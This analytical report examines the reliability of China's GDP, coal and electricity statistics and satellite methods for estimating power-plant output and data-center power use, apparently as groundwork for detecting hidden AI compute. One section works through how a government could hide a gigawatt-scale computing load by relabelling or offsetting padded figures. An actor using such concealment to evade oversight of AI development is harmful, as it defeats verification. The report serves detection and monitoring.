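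Clark and his co-authors have a related problem, which comes from the way they converted their index into GDP growth. They regressed official growth from 2005 to 2012 on the index and used the result as a conversion formula:

estimated growth = *c* + *d* × index

If official growth was 2 points too high throughout those years, the constant *c* and every later estimate are also 2 points too high. Lombard Street Research, a London forecaster, used its own method to calculate growth of 2.9 per cent for late 2015. When Clark and his co-authors applied their conversion to an approximation of Lombard's indicator, they got 6.8 per cent. Their method can show whether growth slowed sharply compared with earlier official figures, but not whether those figures were accurate. Chen and his co-authors estimate that official growth was too high in the years after 2008, which make up about half of those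 used for the conversion.

The two Federal Reserve teams also reached opposite conclusions about whether lending tracks growth. The San Francisco team followed the whole country over time. During the crisis, lending rose because the government wanted to offset the slump, while imports collapsed. The New York team compared provinces within the same year and found that more lending went with more building and more light. A province that borrows more than its neighbours may well be growing faster, but that doesn't mean the country grows faster whenever its banks lend more.

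Rawski's much larger estimate of exaggeration concerns an earlier period and a different statistical system. The finding that GDP had little connection with imports before 2008 gives some support to his doubts, but not to the size of his estimate. The other critics who estimated a gap over several years put it at about 2 percentage points a year, both for the decades before 2000 and for the years after 2008.

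Some economists, including several of the 15 whom CSIS interviewed, think that officials mainly smooth the figures, raising growth in bad years and lowering it in good ones. If so, average growth over a decade could be about right even if most individual years were wrong, and we would expect the index to swing more widely than official GDP. But an index built from three volatile series would swing more than GDP even if officials reported GDP honestly.

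### Services and the pandemic

A growing service sector can make GDP grow faster than electricity use without any falsification. Lardy, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that health care, education and entertainment need little electricity and hardly any freight. Services grew from about 42 per cent of China's GDP when Li met the ambassador to more than half by the end of 2015.

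Suppose industry and services each make up half of an economy, and services use a fifth as much electricity per yuan of output. If industry grows by 2 per cent and services by 8, GDP grows by 5 per cent. Industry accounts for five-sixths of the electricity, so if neither sector changes its efficiency, total use grows by:

(5/6 × 2) + (1/6 × 8) = 3 per cent

A critic who expected electricity to grow as fast as GDP would accuse an honest government of adding 2 percentage points to its growth rate, which is as much as most critics of China allege.

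Li came to share this objection. As premier, he wrote in The Economist in November 2015 that power consumption, rail cargo and new bank credit had become less relevant to judging the economy. He wanted more attention given to jobs, incomes and the environment. Analysts soon spoke of a "new Keqiang index", according to *'New Keqiang index' highlights income level and environment* (2015) from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. Li's argument was sound, but he also had an obvious reason to make it, because his old indicators had turned down.

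The Economist partly defends the Li Keqiang index, arguing that if electricity use drifts away from GDP at a steady pace, an analyst can allow for the drift and still learn from sudden departures from it. The index may also measure industrial activity well. CME Group found a correlation of up to 0.55 between the index and copper prices a year later, compared with about 0.25 at best for official GDP.

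The index missed much of the pandemic's economic damage because it was made from electricity and freight, while shops, airlines and the property market suffered far more than factories, power stations and railways. Some versions use the money supply in place of loans, and this grew quickly in late 2022 because frightened households were saving. The Economist concluded that the pandemic had broken the index and that adding retail sales would have improved it.

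CSIS observed that the Li Keqiang index had stayed fairly close to official GDP growth since early 2020. This is weak support for the official figures, because an index that misses a slump in services can easily agree with GDP figures that understate that slump.

### Whether the components are any more reliable than GDP

All the components of the index are official Chinese figures, and the state owns the railways, the main banks and the large power companies. Li trusted freight and loans because somebody has to pay for them, which makes cargo harder to invent. But the government can still publish a freight total that differs from the one in the railway's accounts. Loan totals can also grow while a failing factory makes nothing, because a bank can keep the factory alive by lending it the money to repay an old debt.

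Official figures for physical quantities can also be false. Movshuk cites a study by Watson and Pauly that predicted fish catches around the world from ocean conditions. The predictions matched reported catches in most regions. But China, where local officials also had growth targets for fish, reported 10.1 million tonnes in 1999, while the model predicted 5.5 million.

Electricity figures have also come under suspicion. China Economic Review's *Provincial puzzle* reported that the official yearbook put growth in electricity use at 9.2 per cent for 2001, although its provincial figures added up to growth of only 7.9 per cent. It suggested that the bureau had raised the national number because foreign economists were using weak energy demand to attack its GDP figures. Nobody has proved this, and a revision to some provinces' totals could produce the same gap. But publicity gives a government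 a motive to adjust a proxy, and Wallace's test works only while officials think that electricity figures don't matter. One of the 15 economists CSIS interviewed said that any index gets manipulated once it becomes popular, and named Li's as an example. Only one of the 15 endorsed Li's index.

Agreement between the index and GDP therefore proves little. A disagreement is more informative, although it still doesn't show which of them is wrong.

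### The dispute since 2024

The same argument continues over recent figures. China reported growth of 5 per cent for 2024, while the Rhodium Group estimated 2.8 per cent. If Rhodium is right, the official rate was nearly 80 per cent too high. The average exaggeration that Martinez found among autocracies was less than half as large, and would have turned 2.8 per cent into a reported 3.8.

Few specialists accept or reject the official figures outright. Of the 15 economists whom CSIS interviewed, two dismissed official GDP altogether and two defended it without reservation. Most of the others were in between, with some stressing progress and others continuing problems. A few thought the long-run trend roughly right but doubted the figures for individual years. Defenders can point to closer supervision of provincial figures and the bureau's willingness to publish a fall in output during the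 pandemic, though critics can reply that it has stopped publishing many data series.

Neither lights nor electricity use can show whether growth was 2.8 or 5 per cent. The difference is well within the typical error of a light-based estimate for one country in one year. Electricity use has grown faster than GDP for much of the 2020s, so anyone who assumed the two move together would conclude that official figures understated growth.

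## How far reported energy and electricity figures can be trusted

Rawski argued that China's growth figures for the late 1990s were false, mainly because official figures showed total energy use falling while reported output rose. Later checks suggest that the energy total was wrong too. If energy use had stayed flat between 1997 and 2000 instead of falling by 12.8 per cent, energy use per unit of output would have dropped by about 20 per cent rather than 30, which is still fast but easier to believe.

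Energy statistics need checking as much as GDP figures do. China has a long record to check because its statisticians publish a great deal and have publicly made several large corrections.

### From the meter to the national table

A power station's meters record what it generates and what it sends to the grid. Grid companies meter the power again where it reaches a factory or block of flats, to bill for it. The readings then reach the national tables by several routes.

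Chinese power companies send some of their data to the energy regulator. Under the government's *Provisions on the Reporting of Information by Electric Power Enterprises*, generating companies report the fuel they buy, burn and hold in stock, and transmission companies report the location and capacity of the power stations on their networks. The two large grid companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, also send daily and monthly operating data under the National Energy Administration's *Statistical Survey System for Energy Industry Monitoring* (2018).

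The National Bureau of Statistics also collects energy data. According to its *Main Contents of the Energy Statistical Survey System*, which covers 2025 and 2026, larger industrial and trading firms and major energy users in other sectors file returns online. Each province compiles its own energy balance, which the bureau reviews. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, publishes another set of figures.

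Ember's *China Methodology* (2026) describes how this energy think tank combines the sources, because none of them is complete on its own.

| Source | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics bureau, monthly | Generation by broad type of power station | Leaves out firms with yearly revenue below 20 million yuan; gives no separate figure for January |
| Statistics bureau, annual | All generation | Appears much later |
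| National Energy Administration, quarterly | Wind, solar, hydropower and bioenergy, including rooftop solar | Preliminary |
| China Electricity Council, annual | Generation by province and fuel | Total for fuel-burning stations is always below the bureau's annual figure |

These sources are less independent than they look, because they all draw on returns from the same companies. The regulator, the bureau and the council can all publish the same wrong number if a power station misreports its output to all three.

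The bureau's *Energy Statistical Reporting System* (2024) has a separate form for major energy users outside industry, which would normally include a large data center. Local statisticians have sometimes asked for more detail, as in 2013, when the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' survey forms included a table just for the energy used by data centers in public institutions. The authorities can therefore know a good deal about data centers' energy use without any of that information appearing in a published total.

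### Where errors enter

Small producers cause the most visible error. The bureau's monthly output figures leave them out, while the energy administration's consumption figures cover the whole country. Bloomberg's *China's Solar Surge Is Making a Missing Power Data Problem Worse* put the resulting gap at less than 1 per cent of generation in 2018 and 3.5 per cent in 2023. In March 2024 it reached 6.2 per cent, or 46.5 TWh, an average load of more than 60 GW. The gap arose because households and farms had put up solar panels and many new wind and solar projects were too small to have to report, not because anyone was hiding output.

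The threshold also distorts comparisons over time. As more firms grow past it, the bureau calculates growth on the larger group but does not revise the earlier level. If it reports 100 TWh one year and 110 TWh the next, with growth of 6 per cent, the comparable figure for the first year is 110 ÷ 1.06, or 103.8 TWh. Ember corrects earlier years this way.

On-site generation is hard to count even at large factories. Steelworks and cement plants often generate electricity from their own waste heat and gas, and the electricity they use themselves does not have to pass through a grid company's meter. China Energy Portal's *2018 detailed electricity statistics* (2019), an English version of the Chinese tables, shows 123.0 TWh from such sources in 2018. The portal's *2019 detailed electricity statistics* (2021) gives 129.0 TWh for the same year, 4.9 per cent more. Total electricity use for 2018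 rose by only 0.6 per cent between the two editions, from 6,900 to 6,940 TWh.

Grid companies usually calculate losses by subtracting the electricity they bill from the electricity that enters their lines, so the figure includes any electricity that was used but not billed. In a country that uses 10,000 TWh a year, including losses, an analyst who assumes losses of 5 per cent when they are really 4.5 per cent will underestimate customers' use by 50 TWh, although the national total will still be correct.

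Statisticians can also change a reported electricity figure by redefining what it covers. China's reported rural electricity use dropped from 971.7 TWh in 2020 to 673.6 TWh in 2021. In reply to a public query made in August 2024, the National Bureau of Statistics (2024) said it had changed both the definition and the source of the data. The old series covered all production and daily life in the countryside apart from state-owned units. The new one covers only farming, forestry, fishing and rural households, so it excludes rural factories. The drop of 298 TWh, equal to a constant load of 34 GW, was due to these changes and not to lower consumption.

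Finally, totals change after publication. China Energy Portal's *2014 detailed electricity statistics* gives China's electricity use in 2014 as 5,564 TWh, while its *2015 detailed electricity statistics* gives 5,639 TWh for the same year. The increase of 75.6 TWh, or 1.4 per cent, is equivalent to a constant load of 8.6 GW. Nearly all of it was in heavy industry, and the figures for services and households barely changed.

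Such a revision can mislead an analyst who mixes editions. In the later tables, electricity use grew by 1.0 per cent in 2015, but comparing the 2015 total with the 2014 figure as first published gives 2.3 per cent. The extra demand would look as if it came from a group of very large new users, although it came from factories that were already running.

### The coal that went missing after 1996

Reported coal figures have a much worse record than electricity figures. In the late 1990s China's national figures showed coal use falling, but totals added up from provincial figures differed. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which compiles energy statistics mainly for rich countries, published a third version. *Verification of energy consumption in China* (Akimoto, Ohara and colleagues, 2006) used pollution to judge between the three.

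Burning coal produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure because it absorbs sunlight at particular wavelengths. In warm weather the gas lasts only hours in the air, so high readings occur close to the chimneys and exhaust pipes that emit it. Akimoto and his co-authors estimated nitrogen oxide emissions by multiplying the fuel use in each set of statistics by an emission rate, then compared the growth in those estimates with satellite readings over the North China Plain.

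The satellite readings rose by about 50 per cent between 1996 and 2002. Emissions rose by 25 per cent according to the provincial data, 15 per cent according to the IEA's and even less according to the national data. Akimoto and his colleagues judged that the provincial figures might just fit within the uncertainties, though they probably still missed some growth after 1999. They advised against using the IEA or national data to estimate emissions in those years.

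This is good evidence that the national series was the worst of the three, but it does not show how much coal was burned. Cars and lorries emit nitrogen oxides too, and a new boiler can emit more or less per tonne of coal than an old one. *NOx emission trends for China, 1995–2004* allowed for changes in technology and estimated that emissions rose 70 per cent, from 10.9 to 18.6 million tonnes, which broadly agreed with satellite data. A researcher who held emission rates fixed could therefore have blamed the coal statistics for part of a gap that new technology caused.

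### Provinces against the capital

The provincial and national totals diverged again later in the 2000s. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated China's carbon dioxide emissions from both the national energy tables and those of 30 provinces. For 2010, the national tables gave 7.7 billion tonnes and the provincial tables gave 9.1 billion, a difference about as large as Japan's annual emissions.

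Most of the discrepancy came from coal. The provinces reported burning or processing 3,910 million tonnes of raw coal, 24 per cent more than the 3,163 million in the national table. The bureau said the provinces used different factors to convert fuels into a common unit. Guan and his co-authors pointed out that this could not explain a gap in raw tonnes, which had not been converted.

They thought two other causes were more likely. The first was poor reporting by small firms, which produced 31 per cent of China's coal in 2009. Many had no proper records or nobody qualified to fill in the forms, and some were mines that had reopened elsewhere after the government ordered them to shut. The second was political pressure. Local officials who inflated GDP needed energy figures to match, while the central government's promise to use 20 per cent less energy per unit of output by 2010 encouraged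 under-reporting. If both pressures were at work, the true figure lay somewhere between the two totals.

Provincial totals for physical output exceeded national ones by 28 per cent for natural gas, 9 per cent for crude oil and 8 per cent for raw coal. The differences for steel, pig iron and cement were only 2 or 3 per cent, perhaps because these goods were easier to count.

### The revision of 2015

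In 2015 China's statistics bureau raised its figures for coal use in every year back to 2000. AFP's *China raises coal use figure by hundreds of millions of tonnes* compared two editions of the statistical yearbook and found that the figure for 2012 had risen by almost 17 per cent, from 3.53 to 4.12 billion tonnes. Measured by energy content, the upward revision was up to 14 per cent, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015).

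The new figures came from an economic census for 2013. Between censuses, the statisticians rely on returns from large firms and samples of small ones, while a census tries to reach every business. In *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*, Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew found that earlier censuses had also led to corrections, typically of 5 to 10 per cent and almost always upwards. The bureau has never officially explained why the corrections are so large.

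Analysts could have seen this one coming. As Korsbakken and his co-authors show, two warning signs had been growing for years:

- The provinces' combined coal use in 2012 was 24 per cent above the national figure.
- Coal supply (production plus net imports, adjusted for changes in stocks) exceeded reported consumption by 274 million tonnes in 2012, or 7.8 per cent. Only the United States and India burned more than that in a year.

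Both gaps almost disappeared in the revised data for 2013. David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, quoted by the American environmental group NRDC, said that the mismatch between supply and use had been only 55 million tonnes in 2009 and fell to 6 million in the revised figures for 2013. He took the improvement as a reason for more confidence. It is one, but statisticians can also make two totals agree by adjusting one to fit the other.

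The Chinese government probably did not hide the missing coal deliberately, since it published the correction in a yearbook. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm whose analysis NRDC summarises, traced most of the coal to small illegal mines and to industrial users other than power stations. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* also says poor quality control was a more likely cause than concealment, and notes that the government had freely published unflattering data.

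Reported growth rates were more reliable than reported levels. Korsbakken and his colleagues found that revisions raised annual growth in coal energy from 2001 to 2013 by an average of 0.38 percentage points, with a typical spread of 0.93 points. As with Nigeria's GDP, a steady undercount barely distorts the trend. The figures are therefore more useful for studying climate trends than for finding a single load, which has to stand out from the level of consumption as well as its trend.

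### Why electricity has a better name than coal or GDP

Economists have usually preferred electricity figures because they are harder to falsify. In 2012 Janet Koech and Jian Wang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used industrial electricity consumption to check China's output figures. Central Banking's *Dallas Fed research questions Chinese growth data* reports that they thought the electricity data less open to political interference.

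Coal is hard to measure accurately because it comes from thousands of mines, may spend months in a heap and varies in quality, so a tonne from one pit can hold far more energy than a tonne from another. Carbon Brief's *Why China's CO2 emissions grew less than feared in 2019* (2020) reports that monthly data implied 4.4 per cent growth in coal supply in 2019, while the annual figures put growth in consumption at 0.7 per cent in energy terms. Small producers, changes in coal quality and unrecorded changes in stocks could explain much of such gaps, but in most years some of the difference remained unexplained. Carbon Brief also reported contradictory coal data for 2022.

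A kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere. Grids store little electricity, so generation and use have to match from second to second. A few large companies do most of the metering, and buyers and sellers both have money at stake in the readings. GDP figures are less reliable than electricity figures because they also depend on the deflator.

The size of past corrections supports this ranking. Statisticians later raised the 2014 electricity total by 1.4 per cent, whereas the census raised the 2013 figure for coal energy by 13.6 per cent. Guan and his colleagues also found that power stations accounted for only 2 per cent of the gap between provincial and national coal figures, or about 15 million tonnes, although roughly half of China's coal is used to generate electricity, according to Carbon Brief.

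However, the figures for fuel burned in power stations have also been revised. NRDC reports that the 2015 revision cut the estimate of the power sector's coal use for 2000 to 2012 by 6.3 per cent, even though it raised the estimate of total coal use.

### Who gains from a false electricity figure

Officials have had reasons to distort electricity data too. In June 2012, ahead of a change of national leadership, the Taipei Times (2012) carried a New York Times report that local officials were forcing power plant managers to hide the extent of China's economic slowdown from Beijing. An executive with access to grid data said that electricity use in Shandong and Jiangsu had fallen by more than 10 per cent in May from a year earlier. An economist with ties to the statistics bureau said that cities and provinces across the country were reporting flat or slightly rising use.

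The bureau replied that the claim was "not rooted in evidence". The executives were anonymous, so readers could not check their account. Coal stocks at Qinhuangdao, a major port, had reached a record 9.5 million tonnes. Weaker demand for power could explain this, but so could strong hydropower output or too many coal shipments. If the executives were right, even the most trusted Chinese indicator was off by around 10 percentage points in two large provinces.

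Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice* notes that local officials could have reasons to understate the figures as well as overstate them. One reason to understate them is the efficiency target that Guan and his colleagues discuss. A province that had to use less energy per yuan of output could meet its target on paper by reporting less energy than it used.

Most of the evidence of Chinese falsification concerns local officials exaggerating their figures, whereas hiding an AI project would require understatement and would involve different people. When a county inflates its output, it deceives Beijing, so the statistics bureau has good reason to catch it. If the central government ordered a secret project, the bureau would be on the same side as the people concealing it. The bureau's efforts to correct local exaggeration show that it wants accurate figures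 for its own use, but not that it would publish all of them.

Exaggeration can even make concealment easier. A province that has padded its electricity total by 10 TWh could supply a new 1 GW project for a year, reduce the padding by the 8.76 TWh the project used, and publish the same total it would have published without the project.

The law does little to change this. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *Energy and Water Statistical Reporting System* (2026) reprints the penalties in China's Statistics Law, which fines businesses up to 100,000 yuan for supplying false data, or up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) in serious cases. That might deter a small factory, but it would hardly deter a company acting on government instructions. The law also requires statisticians to protect secrets. The version quoted in the energy administration's 2018 rules covered state secrets, commercial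 secrets and personal information, and the version now in force adds "work secrets", meaning sensitive official matters that are not state secrets.

None of this is evidence that China or any other state has hidden a computing project in its energy statistics.

### What a false total would have to agree with

Understating a national electricity total is difficult because many other figures depend on it. To take 50 TWh off consumption, statisticians would also have to lower generation or raise losses or exports.

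If they lower the generation figure, it no longer matches the power stations' reported fuel use. A coal-fired station needs about 0.4 kilograms of ordinary coal for each kilowatt-hour, so 50 TWh takes about 20 million tonnes. They would have to lower the stations' reported coal use too, and coal supply would then exceed use by the same amount unless someone also altered the figures for production, imports or stocks. Each change involves another company or office, and another set of records that someone may leak or forget to adjust.

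Provincial figures provide another check. If officials lower only the national total, the provincial figures will add up to more than it. Lowering a single province's figure may put it at odds with that province's industrial output or with the electricity that neighbouring provinces report sending there.

Foreign records can check only the energy that a country trades. Exporting countries keep their own customs data on the coal and gas they ship, and a neighbour's grid company meters the electricity that crosses the border. But China imported 291 million tonnes of coal in 2014 and mined 3,870 million, according to the official figures that Korsbakken and his co-authors cite, so trading partners' records could check only about 7 per cent of its coal supply.

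The precision of these checks depends on how well outsiders know the relationships between the figures. China Energy Portal's tables list coal-fired generation of 4,553 TWh for 2019. An analyst who knew exactly how much coal the stations had burned would still have had to estimate their average efficiency to check that total. A 1 per cent error in that estimate would shift estimated generation by about 46 TWh, equal to a constant load of more than 5 GW.

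A 1 GW load supplied by coal-fired stations would burn about 3.5 million tonnes of coal a year. In the revised accounts for 2013, which Fridley thought much improved, supply and use still differed by 6 million tonnes. In the unrevised accounts for 2012, they differed by 274 million tonnes, which could have included the coal for 78 such loads.

All of these checks test whether totals agree, so they cannot detect electricity use that has been relabelled. If a data center's electricity is recorded under chemicals or metals, generation still equals use, fuel consumption still matches generation, and the provincial figures still add up to the national total. The only trace would be that the industry seems to need slightly more power per tonne of product than before. According to S&P Global, China used more than 10,000 TWh of electricity in 2025, with manufacturing and the rest of the secondary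 sector taking 64 per cent. An extra 8.76 TWh would raise the sector's use by about 0.14 per cent. The increase would be far easier to notice within one industry in one small province, but only if the government published figures in that much detail.

Comparing electricity supply with use also fails to reveal on-site generation that the accounts leave out, because it is missing from both figures. The main thing left to count is then the fuel, and outsiders need evidence about the particular site, such as the satellite measurements of individual power plants that some researchers now make.

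### Figures that no longer appear

These checks depend on governments continuing to publish data. Chinese officials had stopped releasing hundreds of data series by 2025, as Feng and Douglas reported, but they still publish the basic electricity statistics. In August 2026 Ember could still use monthly, quarterly and annual Chinese figures, and the statistics bureau's current rules provide for publishing its main energy data monthly and annually.

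The most useful records were never public. Ember's sources include Carbon Monitor, a research project that estimates daily generation from unpublished China Electricity Council data. Outsiders can use the estimates but can't check the data behind them. They also can't see the grid companies' daily reports or individual firms' returns, where a large steady load would be easiest to spot.

Russia has withheld more of the figures outsiders would use to check its fuel data. It suspended detailed customs statistics in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and its statistical office stopped publishing monthly oil output in 2023. Buyers' customs records can replace part of the missing trade data, but no foreign record shows how much gas Russian power stations burned to supply domestic customers.

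A government may withdraw a series because it is embarrassing, it helps an enemy enforce sanctions, or nobody wants to pay for it, so the gap alone is weak evidence of a hidden project. But without the series, a false total has one fewer figure to match.

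## What satellites show about power plants and data centers

When a government withholds fuel figures or omits on-site generation from its statistics, outsiders can still observe power stations and the buildings that use the electricity by satellite. A coal-fired station gives off steam, heat and exhaust gases, and a data center needs outdoor equipment to remove its heat. Researchers can convert some of these signs into estimates in megawatts, though the errors for any one site are large.

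### Estimating a power station's output from its steam

Water vapour is a better guide than smoke to how hard a power station is running, because efficient stations and those with pollution controls emit little visible smoke. The vapour forms white plumes above the wide, curved cooling towers in which warm water evaporates, and above chimneys with wet scrubbers, which wash sulphur dioxide out of the exhaust and leave it saturated with water.

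Climate TRACE, a coalition that tracks greenhouse gas emissions, uses these plumes to estimate output. Two of its members, WattTime and TransitionZero, developed the method in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024). They used large, mainly coal-fired stations in the United States, Europe and Australia, where public records give hourly output. They matched each satellite image to the output reported at that time, for 74 stations with cooling towers and 99 with scrubbers. They then trained machine-learning models to predict from the image whether a station was running and at what capacity factor, the share of its maximum output it was producing.

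A single image captures only a moment, so a further model combines many of them into an average capacity factor for the previous 30 days. The researchers then applied the models to stations without public records and multiplied:

electricity generated = capacity factor × capacity × hours

A 1,000 MW station with a capacity factor of 0.5 over a year generates 0.5 × 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours, or 4.38 TWh.

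The images come from three satellite systems. PlanetScope photographs a station daily in pixels about 3 metres across, Sentinel-2 every five days at 10 metres, and Landsat 8 every 16 days at 30 metres. PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 gave similar accuracy, and Landsat 8 was worse. Landsat 8 also records heat in pixels 100 metres across, and some of the models used the heat readings alongside the visible plume.

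The method requires a lot of information about a station in advance. The researchers took locations, capacities and cooling types from existing inventories, then marked the towers and chimneys by hand, so the method gives no estimate for a station that no inventory lists.

### How accurate the estimates are

Telling whether a station is running is the easier task. For stations with cooling towers, the models using PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 images scored 0.93 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a model that always answers "on" gets 0.5. For stations outside the training group, the score fell to between 0.74 and 0.78. Even in countries with good records, a couple of hundred images showed steam rising from stations that had reported no output. Some of these mismatches probably reflect a delay between the report and the image, and others an error in the report. The same comparison might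 show that a station is still running after an opaque state claims to have shut it.

Estimating how much a station generates is harder. For stations outside the training group, the typical error in the yearly capacity factor was 0.14 in the United States and Europe and 0.24 in Türkiye. Results for 50 Indian stations were about as good as for the American training stations, which is encouraging because the models were not trained on Indian data. Across all 236 stations with records, the typical error in yearly output was 1.75 TWh, equal to a constant load of 200 MW.

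If a hidden 1 GW project drew its power from the grid and 20 stations each generated 50 MW more to supply it, the increase at each station would be a quarter of the typical error. Adding the stations together helps less than one might hope. If their errors are independent, the typical error in the sum is:

200 MW × √20 = 894 MW

That is nearly as large as the project. Comparing each station with its own past output might work better, because errors that stay the same from year to year would cancel out.

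Other errors affect many stations in the same direction, so they don't cancel out when stations are added together. The satellites pass over in the morning, so the estimates depend on a station's morning output relating to the rest of its day as it does in the training countries. Hot, dry air makes plumes faint. The models also tend to predict middling capacity factors. In Australia, where stations run harder than in most of the training group, the predictions were too low by 0.12 on average. The models would probably also underestimate the capacity factor of a station supplying computers day and night, because it too would run hard.

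Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, independently checked Climate TRACE's figures against a database of American power stations that they had built from federal records of chimney readings and fuel use. For the 65 stations that Climate TRACE had estimated from plumes, its emissions figures for 2019 were on average 1.1 per cent too low. But the differences for individual stations had a standard deviation of 46 per cent, and only 28 of the 65 estimates came within 20 per cent of the database. Some of the difference comes from converting electricity output into carbon dioxide emissions, so the errors in output alone may be smaller. However, many of the stations used to train the models were American, and the method may well do worse in a country with few training stations.

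Most stations have no plume-based estimate. Gurney and his co-authors found that Climate TRACE used satellite images for 12.5 per cent of the 8,333 stations in its database. For the rest, it multiplied each station's capacity by the national average capacity factor for its fuel. Among 1,726 American stations estimated this way, fewer than 9 per cent of the figures were within 20 per cent of the database's values.

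Climate TRACE blends even its plume-based predictions with average capacity factors from country-level data. If those data come from the government being checked, they will pull the published estimate towards the official figure, much as official GDP does when it is included in a growth estimate. An independent check would have to use the predictions made before this blending.

An earlier study by Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, reported higher accuracy, but it grouped power stations by locality, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. It used satellite images to estimate the capacity factors of coal-fired stations, with an average precision of 91 per cent in the United States and 92 per cent in the European Union. It also found that accuracy depended strongly on cloud, how often a satellite passed, the cooling technology and the station's size. Carbon Tracker then applied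 the method to China, and in the World Economic Forum's *Here's how data is going to help us phase out fossil fuels* (2018) it reported that 40 per cent of the country's coal plants could be making losses. That finding also depends on fuel costs and electricity prices, so it does not test the estimates of running hours.

Some satellites measure carbon dioxide itself, so researchers don't have to learn from plumes. The satellites detect how much sunlight the gas absorbs, and researchers work out a station's emissions from the excess downwind of it. Coverage is limited, however. NASA's OCO-2, one of the best-known instruments, observes a narrow strip of ground and cannot see through cloud. One team obtained only 20 estimates for 14 large power stations between 2014 and 2018. Forests, soils and oceans also add and remove carbon dioxide, which hides the emissions of smaller stations. Researchers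 can use these measurements to check whether a large station's report is plausible on a particular day, but they can't yet use them to add up a country's electricity generation.

### Sulphur dioxide and China's chimney monitors

Satellites can also measure other exhaust gases. Researchers used nitrogen dioxide to test China's coal statistics for the late 1990s, and later used sulphur dioxide to test what individual power stations report.

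From July 2014, Chinese coal-fired power stations had to meet a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide. Monitors in their chimneys measured the gas continuously, but the operators had a reason to want low readings. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitor readings with satellite data. After the deadline, the concentrations reported by the monitors fell by 13.9 per cent, while the satellite measure fell only about half as much.

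The reported decline may be accurate even if satellites show only half of it. A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide above an area, including what comes from steelworks and household stoves. If a power station emits half the gas in that area and cuts its emissions by 14 per cent, the total falls by 7 per cent. *Evolution of SO2 and NOx Emissions from Several Large Combustion Plants* also found that reported emissions at several European plants fell more steeply than the satellite readings between 2005 and 2015, and listed other sources of the gas and the time of the satellite's pass as factors to consider.

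Karplus and colleagues also report that the monitors and the satellites agreed least in the key regions that faced the toughest new limits, where stations had most to gain from false readings. Tampering would explain this, but so would a different mix of polluters, if the key regions have more factories near their power stations. The researchers called for closer scrutiny of the monitoring data and did not accuse particular plants.

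The study concerns pollution, and a power station could falsify its sulphur readings while reporting its electricity output correctly. Sulphur dioxide is also an unreliable measure of output, because scrubbers remove it. According to *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter of Anthropogenic Sulfur*, burning a kilogram of coal in China released 12 to 16 grams of the gas before 2007 but only 2 to 3 grams by 2015. Based on the midpoints of those ranges, China could have burned more than five times as much coal without emitting more sulphur dioxide. Anyone using the gas to track electricity generation would have wrongly concluded that generation had collapsed.

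### Power stations that need other evidence

The plume method covers 1,042 stations, which are 3 per cent of the world's total but emit about 32 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fuel-burning stations. It leaves out most gas-fired stations, which do not need sulphur scrubbers, and stations cooled by river or sea water.

Nuclear reactors burn nothing, so there are no exhaust gases to measure. Some have cooling towers, but researchers would need to train a model on reactors before they could estimate output from their steam. Most reactors run close to full power between refuelling stops, though, so an analyst who can tell that one is operating knows roughly how much it generates. To estimate hydropower output, analysts need to know how much water reaches the dam, how far it falls and how much passes through the turbines instead of over the spillway. For wind and solar power, they can count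 turbines and panels in daylight images and estimate output from the weather.

A hidden project connected to the grid can draw on any of these sources, so a check on total supply has to cover all of them. In a country that gets 300 TWh a year from hydropower, a 10 per cent error in the hydropower estimate is 30 TWh, equal to a constant load of 3.4 GW.

### Counting cooling units

A data center may be easier to spot than the extra electricity that supplies it. Computers turn almost all the power they use into heat, and modern AI data centers produce so much that their cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or around the building. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, a research institute that maps these sites, told 404 Media that his team concentrates on cooling because it is a useful clue to power consumption (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

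Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the team gets from a photograph to megawatts. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, then count the units and the fans on each. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, predicts how much heat each unit can remove from the number and width of its fans and the space it takes up. The calculation is then:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

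total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power divided by its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Epoch AI's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, and by industry convention 3 gallons a minute corresponds to 4.396 kW of cooling:

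144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated 237 MW of IT power for the whole site in September 2026.

Such close agreement is unusual. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's estimates were very close in both. Where it had only another estimate to compare with, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's figures were 77 to 118 per cent of that estimate. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these same cases, so they are an easier test than a new site would be. Its further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 MW, that would mean a four in five chance that the true value is between about 360 and 700 MW.

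Mistaking the type of cooling causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 GW, which was not credible for a building of that size. The method does not work for standard Amazon data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

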